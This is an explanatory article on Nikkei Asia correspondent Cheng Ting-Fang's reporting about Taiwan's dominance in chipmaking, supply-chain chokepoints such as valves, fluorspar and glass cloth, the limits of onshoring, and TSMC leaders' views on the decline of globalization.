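# Cheng Ting-Fang's reporting on Taiwan's chip dominance and the risk of war

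## Cheng Ting-Fang's work and Taiwan's place in electronics

Cheng Ting-Fang is the chief tech correspondent of Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of the Japanese media company Nikkei. She works mainly from Taipei and covers the semiconductor industry, its suppliers and how US-China rivalry affects both, according to Terrapinn's *Ting-Fang Cheng* (2026), a conference organizer's biography of her. The beat matters outside the industry because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's leading-edge chips, which use the newest one or two generations of manufacturing technology. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force.

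Cheng often writes with Lauly Li, a tech correspondent at Nikkei Asia since March 2018, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Lauly Li*. In 2022 they and Kim Jaewon, a colleague in South Korea, won the Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade. The National Press Foundation, the American body that gives the award, honored their coverage of how the pandemic, war and the US-Chinese conflict over chips had disrupted supply chains. Peel's *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize* describes the three winning articles. In December 2021 Cheng and Li traced the parts of an iPhone 13 to their origins and found that the supply problems began before COVID-19, because Chinese companies had started stockpiling chips in response to US sanctions. In February 2022, less than 36 hours after Russia invaded Ukraine, they and Kim reported that the war threatened the supply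 of gases that chipmakers need, including neon, 70% of which came from Ukraine. The third article, from July 2022, challenged the belief that Western governments could bring the chip supply chain home.

### How the reporting works

In September 2022, Cheng described her methods on a Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) panel, transcribed as *Covering Tech in Greater China* (2022). Before the pandemic she could visit trade fairs in China, but by 2022 she had to rely on company announcements and long-standing sources, some of whom would not discuss anything sensitive over WeChat or even Microsoft Teams. She thought it extremely difficult to win over new sources in China from outside the country. The industry's structure partly makes up for this, because one device uses parts from many companies. The Taiwanese, American, Japanese and Singaporean ones also do business with China, so a supplier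 outside the country may well know what a customer inside it is ordering. She also advised reporters to keep in touch with people in an industry even when they don't need a figure from them.

The July 2022 investigation by Cheng and Li, for example, was based on five months of work and interviews with more than two dozen senior executives in the US, the EU, Taiwan and Japan. Some spoke on the record, including the chief executive of the Zeiss optics division that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. Others spoke anonymously, including an executive at one of TSMC's Taiwanese suppliers who complained that a box meant to hold 100 parts might arrive with ten. People "familiar with the matter" said that the Dutch toolmaker ASML had extended some delivery times to two years, and the company acknowledged some delays. Nikkei cited its own "supply chain checks" for the claim that one Luxembourg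 firm holds close to 80% of the market for a type of gas valve.

Readers can verify much of this. Named executives can object if a reporter misquotes them, companies reply, and figures from outside research firms can be compared with others. But readers don't know who the unnamed executives are, whether two of them heard the same thing from one person, or what they stood to gain. A supplier that wants customers to order early, for example, benefits if a shortage looks severe. To accept the valve figure, readers have to trust that the reporters asked the right companies.

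Later events sometimes help verify a report. In June 2023 Nikkei Asia reported, citing chip supply chain executives, that TSMC was negotiating with the US government over faster visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers to work on its Arizona plants. The next month Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told analysts that the project lacked skilled workers and that the company might send experienced technicians from Taiwan, as Fortune (2023) reported. Liu's remarks fit the story well but do not confirm the number of engineers or the negotiations.

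### How the industry divides the work

Making an electronic product usually involves several companies in turn. Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC). In its factories, called fabs, machines build up circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are thin discs sliced from a silicon rod (ISDP, 2025). In the next step, packaging, a company cuts the wafer into individual chips, connects each one to a base and encloses it so that it can be mounted on a circuit board. Finally, an assembler such as Foxconn or Quanta Computer, both Taiwanese, builds the boards into phones or servers.

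Some large companies do not fit this division. Intel both designs and manufactures its own processors. Samsung is the biggest maker of memory chips, which TSMC does not make, as Cheng reminded the SOPA panel.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometers, such as 5 or 3. A newer node packs more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. The number is now only a label and matches no part of the chip, although the 2022 investigation describes it as the width of the lines between transistors. Journalists usually explain it that way, and the description was roughly right for much older generations. According to ISDP, manufacturers have used 40-nanometer chips for hard disk drives and graphics processors, and 3-nanometer chips for the iPhone 15 Pro.

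Leading-edge chip production became concentrated in Taiwan partly because the island started out poor. According to a commentary from King's College London, Taiwan in the 1970s had neither the money nor the skills to compete with Japan and the United States in advanced electronics. Officials hesitated because they thought the chip business was too expensive and the key technology was under foreign control, according to the Economics Observatory. Morris Chang, a China-born engineer who had made his career in the US, and Li Kwoh-ting, a minister who shaped much of Taiwan's industrial policy, responded with TSMC, which opened in 1987 to manufacture chips and leave design to others. This made it easier for a latecomer to enter the industry and reassured customers that they could hand over their designs without strengthening a competitor.

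The lead then reinforced itself. Each new node costs more to develop and equip than the last, but a foundry with many customers can fill an expensive fab, learn from the volume how to waste fewer chips, and fund the next node from the proceeds. Rivals with fewer orders fell behind. Lower costs also helped Taiwan. Even with subsidies, a fab for older nodes costs roughly 10% more to build in the US than in Taiwan and up to 35% more to run, according to Haver Analytics, which adds that mainland China is cheaper still but lacks access to leading-edge technology. Despite its strong position, Taiwan relies on foreign chip designs and imported machines.

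### Market shares and the "90%" figure

TSMC's share of worldwide foundry revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by the Taipei research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). No other foundry is close. SMIC, China's largest foundry, is catching up with Samsung, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The revenue figures below come from the same TrendForce study, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

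| Foundry | Revenue, Q2 2026 | Change on previous quarter | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | about $40.2 billion | +12.1% | 72.5% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | $3.26 billion | +1.8% | 5.9% |
| SMIC (China) | over $3 billion | +20% | 5.4% |

These figures are shares of company revenue. TSMC's share includes revenue from its plants abroad, and the market total excludes Samsung's memory chips and the processors Intel makes for itself. TSMC's share of the number of chips made is smaller, because a leading-edge wafer sells for far more than one made with older technology.

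The best-known statistic about Taiwan, that it makes 90% of the world's chips, is true only of the most advanced ones. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) reports that Taiwan accounted for nearly two-thirds of global semiconductor output in 2025, while TSMC made over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI. Even the two-thirds figure seems to cover only foundry work. Memory is a huge part of the chip business and its leader is South Korean, so all the memory makers, plus Intel, would be hard to fit into the remaining third.

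The meaning of "most advanced" also changes over time. In the 2022 investigation it meant 5-nanometer chips. In September 2023 few companies besides Apple had adopted 3-nanometer chips, and in the second quarter of 2026 TSMC earned its first revenue from 2-nanometer chips. A 2022 statement about Taiwan's hold on the most advanced chips was therefore about technology that is now two generations old.

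If leading-edge means the newest two generations, leading-edge chips brought in 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's accounts put the 2-nanometer node at 8% and the 3-nanometer node at 33%, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, an earnings report on the Korean site iNews24. Another 28% came from 5 nanometers, 10% from 7 nanometers, and the remaining 21% from older nodes.

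### The "indispensable economy" story

In May 2023, Nikkei Asia examined that older and humbler production in "How Taiwan became the indispensable economy", published with the Financial Times, the London newspaper that Nikkei owns. The story then led the weekly edition of June 1, Nikkei Asia's *Taiwan* (2023). According to the story, the world depends on Taiwan for much more than leading-edge processors. The dependence extends to Wi-Fi chips, to modems, which connect a phone to the mobile network, and beyond chips to camera lenses.

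Such parts are cheap next to a processor, but a phone maker cannot ship a phone without its modem or its lens. Carmakers had already learned in the chip shortage of 2021 that a missing part can do more damage than its price suggests. Cars mostly use older, inexpensive chips, and the industry built 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because it could not get enough of them, according to the 2022 investigation. A company that wants to leave Taiwan therefore has to find new sources for many parts, and the suppliers it would have to replace include Taiwanese designers as well as manufacturers. MediaTek, for example, designs phone processors, modems and Wi-Fi chips, and has TSMC make its most advanced products.

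Cheng had made a similar point on the SOPA panel the year before, when she said that "TSMC is only one key player" in a much larger network of suppliers. How far her point holds will differ from part to part. Boston Consulting Group calls an item a chokepoint when 65% or more of it comes from one country or region, and leading-edge processors easily meet that threshold. "Indispensable" is a strong word for a lens or a Wi-Fi chip until someone has counted the alternatives outside Taiwan and estimated how fast they could expand.

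The story also found that interdependence between Taiwan, China and the US had deepened even as the prospect of a conflict rose. Nikkei Asia reported that companies feared a war but struggled to leave. Fortune (2023) reported that, as of December 2022, 47% of the members of the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan had revised their business continuity plans or intended to. US policy that summer was consistent with the deepening interdependence. While Washington was tightening controls on technology for China, it planned to extend the waivers that let Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers keep supplying their plants there, which Nikkei Asia (2023) attributed to a wish to avoid supply chain turmoil.

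### What AI demand has changed

The boom in generative AI had only begun to show in the industry's orders when that story appeared. On September 6, 2023, Nikkei Asia reported from SEMICON Taiwan, a trade fair where Cheng also took photographs, that TSMC expected limits on the output of AI chips to last a year and a half. TSMC could make the processors but did not have enough capacity for an advanced form of packaging called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which sets a processor and its memory side by side on a shared layer of silicon so data can pass between them quickly. "It is not the shortage of AI chips," Mark Liu told Nikkei, a remark that Shilov (2023) quoted the next day in *TSMC*. Liu said TSMC could meet about 80% of demand.

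Nearly every company designing AI processors used CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology. The industry now depended on TSMC for a second step of production, which had long been the cheap and unglamorous part of chipmaking.

Liu's year and a half ended in early 2025. The packaging shortage may have eased by then, but the wider shortage had not. At the 2026 shareholders' meeting C.C. Wei, who succeeded Liu as head of the company, said TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for AI chips for years, All About Industries reported. By then the fabs themselves were also short of capacity. Processors for AI servers kept TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometer lines full in the second quarter of 2026, according to 蘇. Building fabs outside Taiwan has brought buyers little relief so far. Tom's Hardware reported that customers had already claimed the output of TSMC's Arizona site through 2027.

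All this has made the foundry market more concentrated. 童 (2026) calculates in *全球晶圓代工產值再創新高*, a Newtalk column, that TSMC took nearly 80% of the revenue the ten largest foundries added in that quarter. TrendForce's totals support this figure. The ten together earned nearly $53.49 billion, 11.5% more than in the quarter before, and about $4.3 billion of the roughly $5.5 billion gain went to TSMC. Because TSMC holds 72.5% of the market, winning close to 80% of the market's growth will raise its share further. Part of TSMC's revenue increase came from price, since it earned more on each wafer as well as selling more of them.

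Taiwan also assembles AI servers, making around 90% of the world's supply, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. This figure is separate from the 90% figure for chips, and it is less precise because Taiwanese companies also assemble servers in Mexico and the United States.

In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, published in October by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Chen (2026) reported that TSMC's revenue in dollars is on course to grow 44% in 2026. Chen's unnamed supply-chain sources thought the revenue growth mattered less than the tone of the earnings call, in which TSMC asserted its bargaining power more openly than before. Customers have few alternatives. Samsung won new orders for advanced chips in the second quarter and raised its prices for them, but its market share still fell.

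## Why factories abroad do not end the dependence

Governments have tried to reduce Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking mainly by paying companies to build factories elsewhere, a policy known as onshoring. In the last week of July 2022, the US Senate approved the $52 billion CHIPS Act. The EU was planning a €45 billion program, and Japan had promised TSMC ¥476 billion (about $3.5 billion) toward its first factory there. In *The resilience myth* (2022), Nikkei Asia's cover story the same week as the Senate vote, Cheng and Li warned that chip supply chains were becoming more brittle.

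In 2022 TSMC struggled to equip its fabs. In March JK Lin, the company's head of supply chain management, took a task force to the US to find out why machines were taking up to 18 months to arrive. In June another team went to Japan. Screen Semiconductor Solutions, one of the few makers of machines that clean wafers, gave the team a list of parts that Screen could not get, including valves, tubes, pumps and plastic containers.

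Cheng and Li argue that a government can subsidize a fab, but the fab still needs hundreds of machines, chemicals, gases and spare parts. For many of these, only a few companies in the world have products that have passed chipmakers' tests for purity and precision. A new fab therefore buys from the same suppliers as existing fabs and competes with them for the same parts. Suppliers can't quickly build plants near the new fabs, either. An executive at the Japanese chemical company Daikin told Nikkei Asia that a chemical plant takes even longer to build than a fab because of environmental assessments and safety rules.

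### From a valve to a mine

The chemical valve is the clearest example. A fab pipes corrosive chemicals and ultrapure water to its machines, and a valve that sheds a few particles can ruin the chips. According to Nikkei Asia, the qualified makers are CKD and Advance Electric of Japan and Entegris of the US. Newcomers find it harder to enter the market because some of these parts also have military uses, so their makers must follow export rules under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries.

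Manufacturers make the valves from fluoropolymers, plastics that withstand harsh chemicals. Only two companies, Chemours of the US and Daikin, supply the fluoropolymer PFA. The raw material for fluoropolymers is the mineral fluorspar, and China mines nearly 60% of it, according to the market research company IndexBox. Mexico is second with 10.8%. A fab in Arizona that uses American valves may therefore still depend on fluorspar mined in China.

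The US is less exposed to a loss of Chinese fluorspar than the 60% suggests. It bought 64% of its imported fluorspar from Mexico and only 10% from China in 2021–24, according to the US Geological Survey's summary *Fluorspar* (2026). When safety inspections constrained Chinese supply in 2024, world output barely fell, from 9.53 million to 9.5 million tons, the Survey's *Fluorspar* (2025) estimated. A Chinese export ban would be much worse, because other buyers would then bid for Mexican fluorspar and the US government has no stockpile.

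PFA may be harder to replace than the mineral. The US has one of the two makers, and Chemours plans to double the capacity of some processes at its Fayetteville plant. But the oceanographer Rainer Lohmann said in E&E News' *‘Forever chemicals’ industry aims to capitalize on AI boom* that fluoropolymer factories in the US and Europe all seem to have polluted their surroundings, so neighbors are reluctant to see them expand.

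The valves on gas cylinders are a separate product, made of steel and other alloys. Rotarex, a Luxembourg firm with close to 80% of that market, makes them only in Luxembourg. Because a leak can cause an explosion, governments have to certify each design, and some executives told Nikkei Asia that a company starting from nothing would need 10 to 20 years to get every government's approval. Two Japanese firms, BBB Neriki Valve and Hamai Industries, already qualify and could presumably expand much sooner, though hardly fast enough to replace Rotarex in an emergency.

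### Why ASML wants only one mirror maker

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers for leading-edge chips. Zeiss, in Germany, makes all the mirrors that guide the light in these machines. The two companies have worked together for nearly 30 years. Several executives told Nikkei Asia that a new optical partner would need at least five to ten years of joint development to produce even initial results.

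In June 2023, Nikkei Asia interviewed Christophe Fouquet, then ASML's chief business officer, at the company's headquarters in the Netherlands, where Cheng took the photographs. In *Top equipment maker sources globally while keeping most production in Netherlands*, he called decoupling, the splitting of the chip supply chain into separate national ones, "extremely difficult and extremely expensive". ASML chooses to buy its mirrors only from Zeiss. Fouquet said the investment in Zeiss's optics was so large that making them in two or three places would cost too much. For less advanced parts, though, ASML looks for several suppliers. It expected to keep 80% to 90% of its production at headquarters until at least 2026.

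Fouquet has a commercial interest in the argument because ASML sells to chipmakers worldwide and would lose customers if governments divided the market. But his point about cost does not depend on his motives. Few companies buy EUV machines, and a second mirror maker would have to recover the same research costs from half the sales. A government that wanted a second mirror maker would have to keep subsidizing it.

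By May 2026, the San Francisco startup Substrate had raised more than $100 million to build a machine to compete with ASML's, and there were reports that former ASML engineers in China had partly reverse-engineered the technology, according to an interview reposted by AIChief. Neither effort has yet given chipmakers a second supplier.

### Fifty chokepoints and China's slow decade

Cheng and Li cite a count of at least 50 chokepoints across the industry from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby. The US dominates design software and at least 23 types of equipment, while Japan leads in wafers and in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. In the study, Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues add that some chokepoints carry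 more risk than others.

The count of 50 is also a poor guide to how many single failures could stop a fab, though it is good evidence that production is geographically concentrated. In the valve example, fluorspar, at nearly 60%, falls short of BCG's 65% threshold. PFA might too, depending on how Chemours and Daikin split the market, although losing either company would be a disaster for chipmakers. Yet an item that a dozen Japanese companies made in a dozen cities would qualify.

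China has tried hardest to build a complete chip supply chain at home. It launched a national chip fund of 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and added 204 billion in 2019. Yet fabs in China produced only 16.7% of the chips the country needed in 2021, up from 12.7% ten years earlier. Foreign firms such as TSMC and Samsung own many of those fabs. But companies headquartered in China supplied just 6.6% of the market, according to Evertiq's *China-based IC production to represent 21.2% of China IC market in 2026*.

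Progress since then has been slow as well. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) projected chip output in China at $33.6 billion for 2025, about 18% of the country's $183 billion market. China's official goal for that year was 70%.

These numbers support Cheng and Li's claim that money alone does not build a supply chain, with two qualifications. The fund began three years into the decade they cover, and new fabs take years to reach full output. The US and its allies have also restricted which machines Chinese companies can buy, an obstacle that a fab in Arizona or Germany does not face.

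### Partial backup and friendly suppliers

The argument is convincing against full self-sufficiency, but few governments outside China were aiming for that. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already said that no country or continent could be entirely self-sufficient. Morris Chang was also talking about full self-sufficiency when he warned that an American supply chain would stay incomplete even after hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

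Some executives in the investigation saw a case for a more limited expansion. JT Hsu, BCG's head of semiconductors, thought even 70% to 80% self-reliance would be extremely tough, but told Nikkei Asia that it was time to build some "redundant" capacity to absorb shocks. Kevin Gorman of Merck Electronics said local plants made sense if the main customers shared the risk. Entegris chief executive Bertrand Loy was investing in only some countries and products because his company could not afford to be everywhere. Suppliers and consultants can profit from such projects, but their position is coherent, and it makes "myth" too strong a word.

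Varas and colleagues estimate that covering all US chip consumption from American fabs would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $400 billion in government incentives. A $50 billion program could bring 19 advanced fabs, enough for what they call a minimum viable capacity to supply national security systems, aerospace and critical infrastructure. The lobby behind the study wanted a program of about that size, so the smaller figure deserves some suspicion. But the gap is so wide that covering all consumption would probably still cost far more, even if that figure is wrong.

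The value of backup capacity also depends on what it is meant to survive. If a cross-strait conflict cut off Taiwan, mirrors from Germany and valves from Japan could still reach a fab in Arizona. The fab could keep running even though it depended on half a dozen countries, provided it did not need Taiwanese parts or packaging. In "The resilience myth", Cheng and Li show that a new fab does not make a country independent. The main gap in their argument is that a country that mainly fears losing Taiwan doesn't need to be independent of everyone.

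*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the BCG study, suggests that some suppliers do move with the fabs. Makers of bulk gases, simple acids and older photoresists have good reason to build nearby, because these materials are costly to ship and many companies can make them. Makers of EUV photoresist prefer to keep production in their home countries, where they can protect their secrets and control quality. Equipment makers are spreading their training and research centers more than their market power.

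They forecast that more than 40% of the capacity for chips below 10 nanometers would be outside Taiwan and South Korea by 2032, up from almost nothing in 2022. Taiwan would still have 47%. Packaging is spreading more slowly. About two-thirds of the packaging and testing plants that companies announced from 2020 to 2023 were in Taiwan or mainland China.

Janet Yellen, then US treasury secretary, proposed "friendshoring", or buying from countries one can count on. The economist Yasuyuki Todo made a similar case for Japan in *Focus of Economic Security*. He argued that too much onshoring makes supply chains more fragile, since one earthquake could then hit everything at once. In his view, Japan does not need every step at home as long as the rest are in countries that pose no security risk.

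Friendshoring can still fail if allies have disputes. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresist to South Korea, a fellow US ally, during a trade dispute. Friendshoring also depends on which countries join. When the Hungarian institute HIIA analyzed Pax Silica, a US-led group that wants a chip and AI supply chain without China, neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands had signed, and the group had too little capacity for refining minerals.

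Countries outside the circle of friends can expect restricted access to materials that few companies make. The Japanese company Ajinomoto has over 95% of the market for an insulating film used in chip packaging. It has reportedly told customers in mainland China that it will cut their supply by 30%, according to James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. The news followed Chinese curbs on rare earth exports.

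### The idle factories that have not appeared

Cheng and Li also warned that if many countries built their own supply chains, the world would have far more capacity than it needed and some of the new fabs might sit idle. This was a reasonable worry in 2022, when consumer spending on electronics was slowing. The industry went into a downturn the next year.

*Chip supply chains shift* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a report that Google, AMD, Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD are turning to Samsung because TSMC's leading-edge fabs are full in 2026. Spare capacity outside Taiwan would have sold immediately. The warning has so far been wrong about these chips because of an AI boom that few people expected. Fouquet said in May that he had not seen the boom coming at all.

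The question is still open for older chips. Varadarajan and colleagues warned in 2024 that subsidies could produce a glut of them, and expected China's share of capacity at 28 nanometers and older to rise from 33% to 37% by 2032. A shortage of AI processors will not bring enough orders to fill the fabs that make these older chips.

The investigation's other warning, about bottlenecks among suppliers, has held up much better. Bill Chiu, the chairman of the Taiwanese supplier Gudeng, said the biggest constraint on new leading-edge capacity was getting EUV machines rather than building fabs (Huang, 2026, *Gudeng flags EUV supply constraints as advanced-chip expansion accelerates*). Some of the shortages are circular, since companies that make chip-testing machines cannot get enough chips to put in them (Wang, 2026, *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch*).

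### Glass cloth

In January 2026 Nikkei Asia reported a shortage of glass cloth that closely fits the 2022 argument. Glass cloth is a fabric of very fine glass fibers inside the substrate, the base that connects a chip to its circuit board. The most advanced kind, T-glass, barely expands when heated. The Japanese company Nittobo has about 90% of the T-glass market, according to TrendForce. Nittobo's net income the previous year was just over $37 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage*, far less than the profits of the companies now competing for its cloth.

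Apple was among the first to use the material for iPhone chips, and then Nvidia, Google and Amazon needed it for AI processors. Apple sent staff to Japan and approached government officials there, and Nvidia and AMD sent people to Nittobo, with little success. "No additional capacity is no additional capacity, even if you pressure Nittobo," one source told Nikkei Asia, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly faces critical chip component shortage*.

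New suppliers face the same problem as a new valve maker. Each fiber has to be much thinner than a hair, perfectly round and free of bubbles, and no chip company wants to risk an expensive processor on a substrate that might fail. Apple nevertheless looked for a backup supplier, sending employees to Grace Fabric Technology, a small Chinese producer, and asking Mitsubishi Gas Chemical to help oversee its quality.

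Past slumps may help explain why such suppliers run short. Fortune (2021) reported that substrate makers hesitated to expand during that year's shortage because they had lost money in earlier downturns, and that analysts expected supply to grow more slowly than demand. Fear of idle factories can cause a shortage, especially when a supplier is small and its customers might leave after the boom ends.

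Nittobo plans to spend another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) and raise T-glass capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026). The CHIPS Act's $52 billion is about 400 times that investment, but money would not have given a competitor Nittobo's decades of practice.

A second group of glass cloth suppliers is nevertheless forming. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) names Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech, which still have to reduce their defect rates and pass customers' tests. All three are Taiwanese, and Japan's Nittobo is putting part of its new capacity in Taiwan. If these plans succeed, chipmakers will depend less on Nittobo but more on Taiwan, even though governments have been paying them to build factories elsewhere.

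## What Morris Chang, Mark Liu and C.C. Wei said about globalization

TSMC's leaders have also argued that chip production is hard to move. They know the costs better than outside analysts do, but TSMC benefits if governments believe them and don't subsidize its rivals. The company has kept building factories abroad while its leaders make this argument.

### Morris Chang on talent and cost

In November 2019 Chang, TSMC's founder, told employees at the company's annual sports event that the world was "no longer placid" and that TSMC was gaining "a vital position with strategic importance". He said TSMC's safeguards were its technology, its manufacturing and its customers' trust. By the time the Taipei Times quoted the speech in 2021, Washington had persuaded TSMC to plan a $12 billion plant in Arizona, and Japan wanted a TSMC plant too.

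In a 2021 speech in Taiwan, Morris Chang attributed the island's strengths in chipmaking almost entirely to its people. He expanded on this in an April 2022 podcast by two Washington think tanks, transcribed as the Brookings Institution's *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* (2022). He said the US had plenty of manufacturing talent in the 1950s and 1960s, but engineers later moved into better-paid chip design and business graduates went to Wall Street. Chang thought this was fine for the country, although it was bad for anyone trying to run a fab there.

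Chang's evidence on cost was a plant TSMC had run for 25 years in Camas, Washington. The company changed the managers and sent engineers from Taiwan. Performance improved, but the same product still cost about 50% more to make than in Taiwan. TSMC kept the plant because it made money, but never expanded it. Chang expected US subsidies to buy a little more production at uncompetitive prices, and called the effort "a very expensive exercise in futility".

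The Camas comparison is good evidence because one company made the same product in both places for decades, so inexperience can't explain the cost gap. But Camas is a single plant with about a thousand workers, and Chang himself noted that Arizona would be larger and more advanced. Haver Analytics gave a lower estimate of the extra running cost for older nodes, at up to 35%. The hosts disclosed that Brookings receives money from TSMC.

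Chang's use of the word "futility" depends on his stated assumption that there would be no war over Taiwan. Governments are paying for fabs partly as insurance against such a war, so the spending looks like a waste to anyone who assumes there won't be one.

### "Globalization is almost dead"

On December 6, 2022, President Biden and the heads of Apple, Nvidia and AMD came to Phoenix to celebrate the arrival of the first machines at TSMC's new fab. "Globalization is almost dead. Free trade is almost dead," Chang, then 91, said in a short speech, adding that he didn't expect them back "for a while".

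The wording comes from an unofficial transcription in Interconnect's newsletter post *Globalization is Dead and No One is Listening*. The post complained that only Nikkei and a handful of Taiwanese outlets had covered the speech. Western media soon picked it up, and Bloomberg quoted the line on December 17.

The rest of the speech was more hopeful. Chang recalled that building fabs in America had been his dream, and that problems with cost, people and culture in Camas had turned it into "a nightmare fulfilled". This time TSMC had hired almost 600 engineers in the US and trained them in Taiwan for a year or more, alongside about as many Taiwanese engineers. He expected Arizona to succeed. This is compatible with what he had said in April, since a plant can run well and still be expensive. Interconnect took the training as a sign that TSMC could not find enough qualified Americans.

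On March 16, 2023, Chang told a forum held by Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine that his earlier estimate, that making chips costs 50% more in the US than in Taiwan, had been too low and that US costs might be twice Taiwan's, the Taipei Times reported. He partly blamed work culture. If a machine breaks at one in the morning in Taiwan, he said, the fab has replaced it by two, while an American fab would wait until the next day. Such delays could plausibly explain some of the gap, but his example doesn't justify raising the estimate from 50% to 100%.

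At the same forum he supported US efforts to slow China's chip industry and revised what he had said in Phoenix. He now said that globalization in chips was dead but free trade was "not quite that dead", according to a Reuters report on the South African site TechCentral. Onshoring puzzled him because, he said, the defense industry needs very few chips, so he did not see why security called for so much domestic capacity. Friendshoring also puzzled him because it seemed to exclude Taiwan, which the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had called too dangerous to rely on.

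Chang's point about defense is too narrow, because hospitals, power grids and phone networks also need chips. Boston Consulting Group included critical infrastructure in its minimum for US capacity.

He also predicted that higher costs would stop or slow the spread of chips into more products. So far demand has grown instead, and TSMC is selling more wafers at higher prices. But the company still makes most of its chips in Taiwan, so the prediction has not really been tested.

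### Joseph Nye's reply

The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye answered Chang in Project Syndicate in March 2023. Nye defined globalization as the growth of interdependence across continents. Trade is only one form of it. Migration, disease, religion and military power have also connected continents for centuries, as when the plague spread from Asia to Europe. Nye argued that technology drives globalization by making distance matter less. He thought the US-China rivalry might disrupt economic arrangements, but he did not expect interdependence to decline sharply.

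Chang's claim about chips was narrower, so he could accept all of this and still be right. In July 2023, the day after China announced export controls on metals used in chipmaking, he described a world in which countries allow exchange only if it does not harm their national security, technological supremacy or economic leadership. "But can this still be considered globalisation?" he asked, according to a news report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki.

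By Nye's definition, globalization can survive as long as countries depend on one another, and in chipmaking they still do. A fab in Arizona needs German mirrors and Japanese valves whatever Washington's trade policy is. But TSMC can no longer sell to any customer it chooses. Chang said on the Brookings podcast that the company had prospered as a supplier to everybody, and that US restrictions on sales to the Chinese company Huawei had ended "those good days".

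### Mark Liu on the free flow of information

Chang credited Liu, TSMC's chairman until 2024, with the decision to build in Arizona. During Donald Trump's first term, Liu told a semiconductor conference in Taipei that chipmakers had benefited for four decades from the free global flow of information. He warned that geopolitical tension would raise production costs and stiffen competition, the South China Morning Post reported.

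If know-how matters that much, a local fab may add less security than it appears to. In July 2023, Liu told analysts that the Arizona fab needed experienced technicians from Taiwan. Until local staff can run such a plant and fix its problems alone, a conflict that cut off Taiwan would also cut the plant off from some of the people it relies on.

This objection is weaker than the one about cost, because training can overcome it. Once the engineers have learned the process, their knowledge stays at the plant even if flights from Taipei stop.

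### C.C. Wei on trust and Taiwan's lead

Eleven days after Chang's Phoenix speech, Wei, then chief executive, spoke at a Monte Jade Science and Technology Association forum in Taipei. Nikkei Asia reported the speech under the headline "Geopolitical rivalries distorting chip market", with a photograph by Cheng. Wei said that export controls and product bans destroy, or at least reduce, the efficiency gained under globalization. He was most scared that "mutual trust and cooperation among countries is beginning to weaken", according to *TSMC CEO warns of weakening trust among countries* by the Bloomberg reporter Wu (2022). That week the US government had blacklisted dozens more Chinese technology companies.

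Wei criticized the controls more strongly than Chang did three months later, and he urged politicians to find another solution. He also had more to lose from the controls. China brought in 10% to 12% of TSMC's revenue at the time, according to the Taipei Times (2022). North American customers brought in more than 60%, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Amid Geopolitical Gale, Taiwan’s Chipmakers Chart New Course* (2023), so Wei could not risk a quarrel with Washington either.

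He was also speaking to a Taiwanese audience worried about "de-Taiwanization", the movement of the chip industry abroad. According to the Indian magazine Swarajya, he said that building a fab does not by itself create a competitive advantage. TSMC had needed more than 30 years and its suppliers' help to gain its advantage. On December 29, Cheng photographed the company's ceremony in Tainan marking the start of 3-nanometer production. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had spent $60 billion on advanced production in Taiwan.

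Wei, by then chairman as well as chief executive, was blunter at a news conference after the shareholders' meeting in Hsinchu on June 4, 2026. He noted that a South Korean competitor said it would catch up within ten years, but had set the same goal 20 years earlier. He called the idea "totally a pipe dream" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He thought no country could easily match Taiwan's AI supply chain in the short term.

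Saying this suits TSMC because it discourages foreign subsidies for rivals and reassures people at home. Market results support Wei so far, since Samsung remains far behind. But over several decades, Taiwan's own history is a counterexample. Chang told the Brookings podcast that the government chip project that TSMC grew out of had fallen further behind American and Japanese companies every year.

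### Customers or governments?

Wei said in the 2022 speech that TSMC builds plants abroad to satisfy customers, not because foreign governments ask. The plant in Kumamoto, Japan, was meant to help Sony supply enough chips to TSMC's biggest customer, by which he meant Apple. Apple would also be the biggest customer in Arizona. But Chang had told the Brookings podcast in April that TSMC went to Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government".

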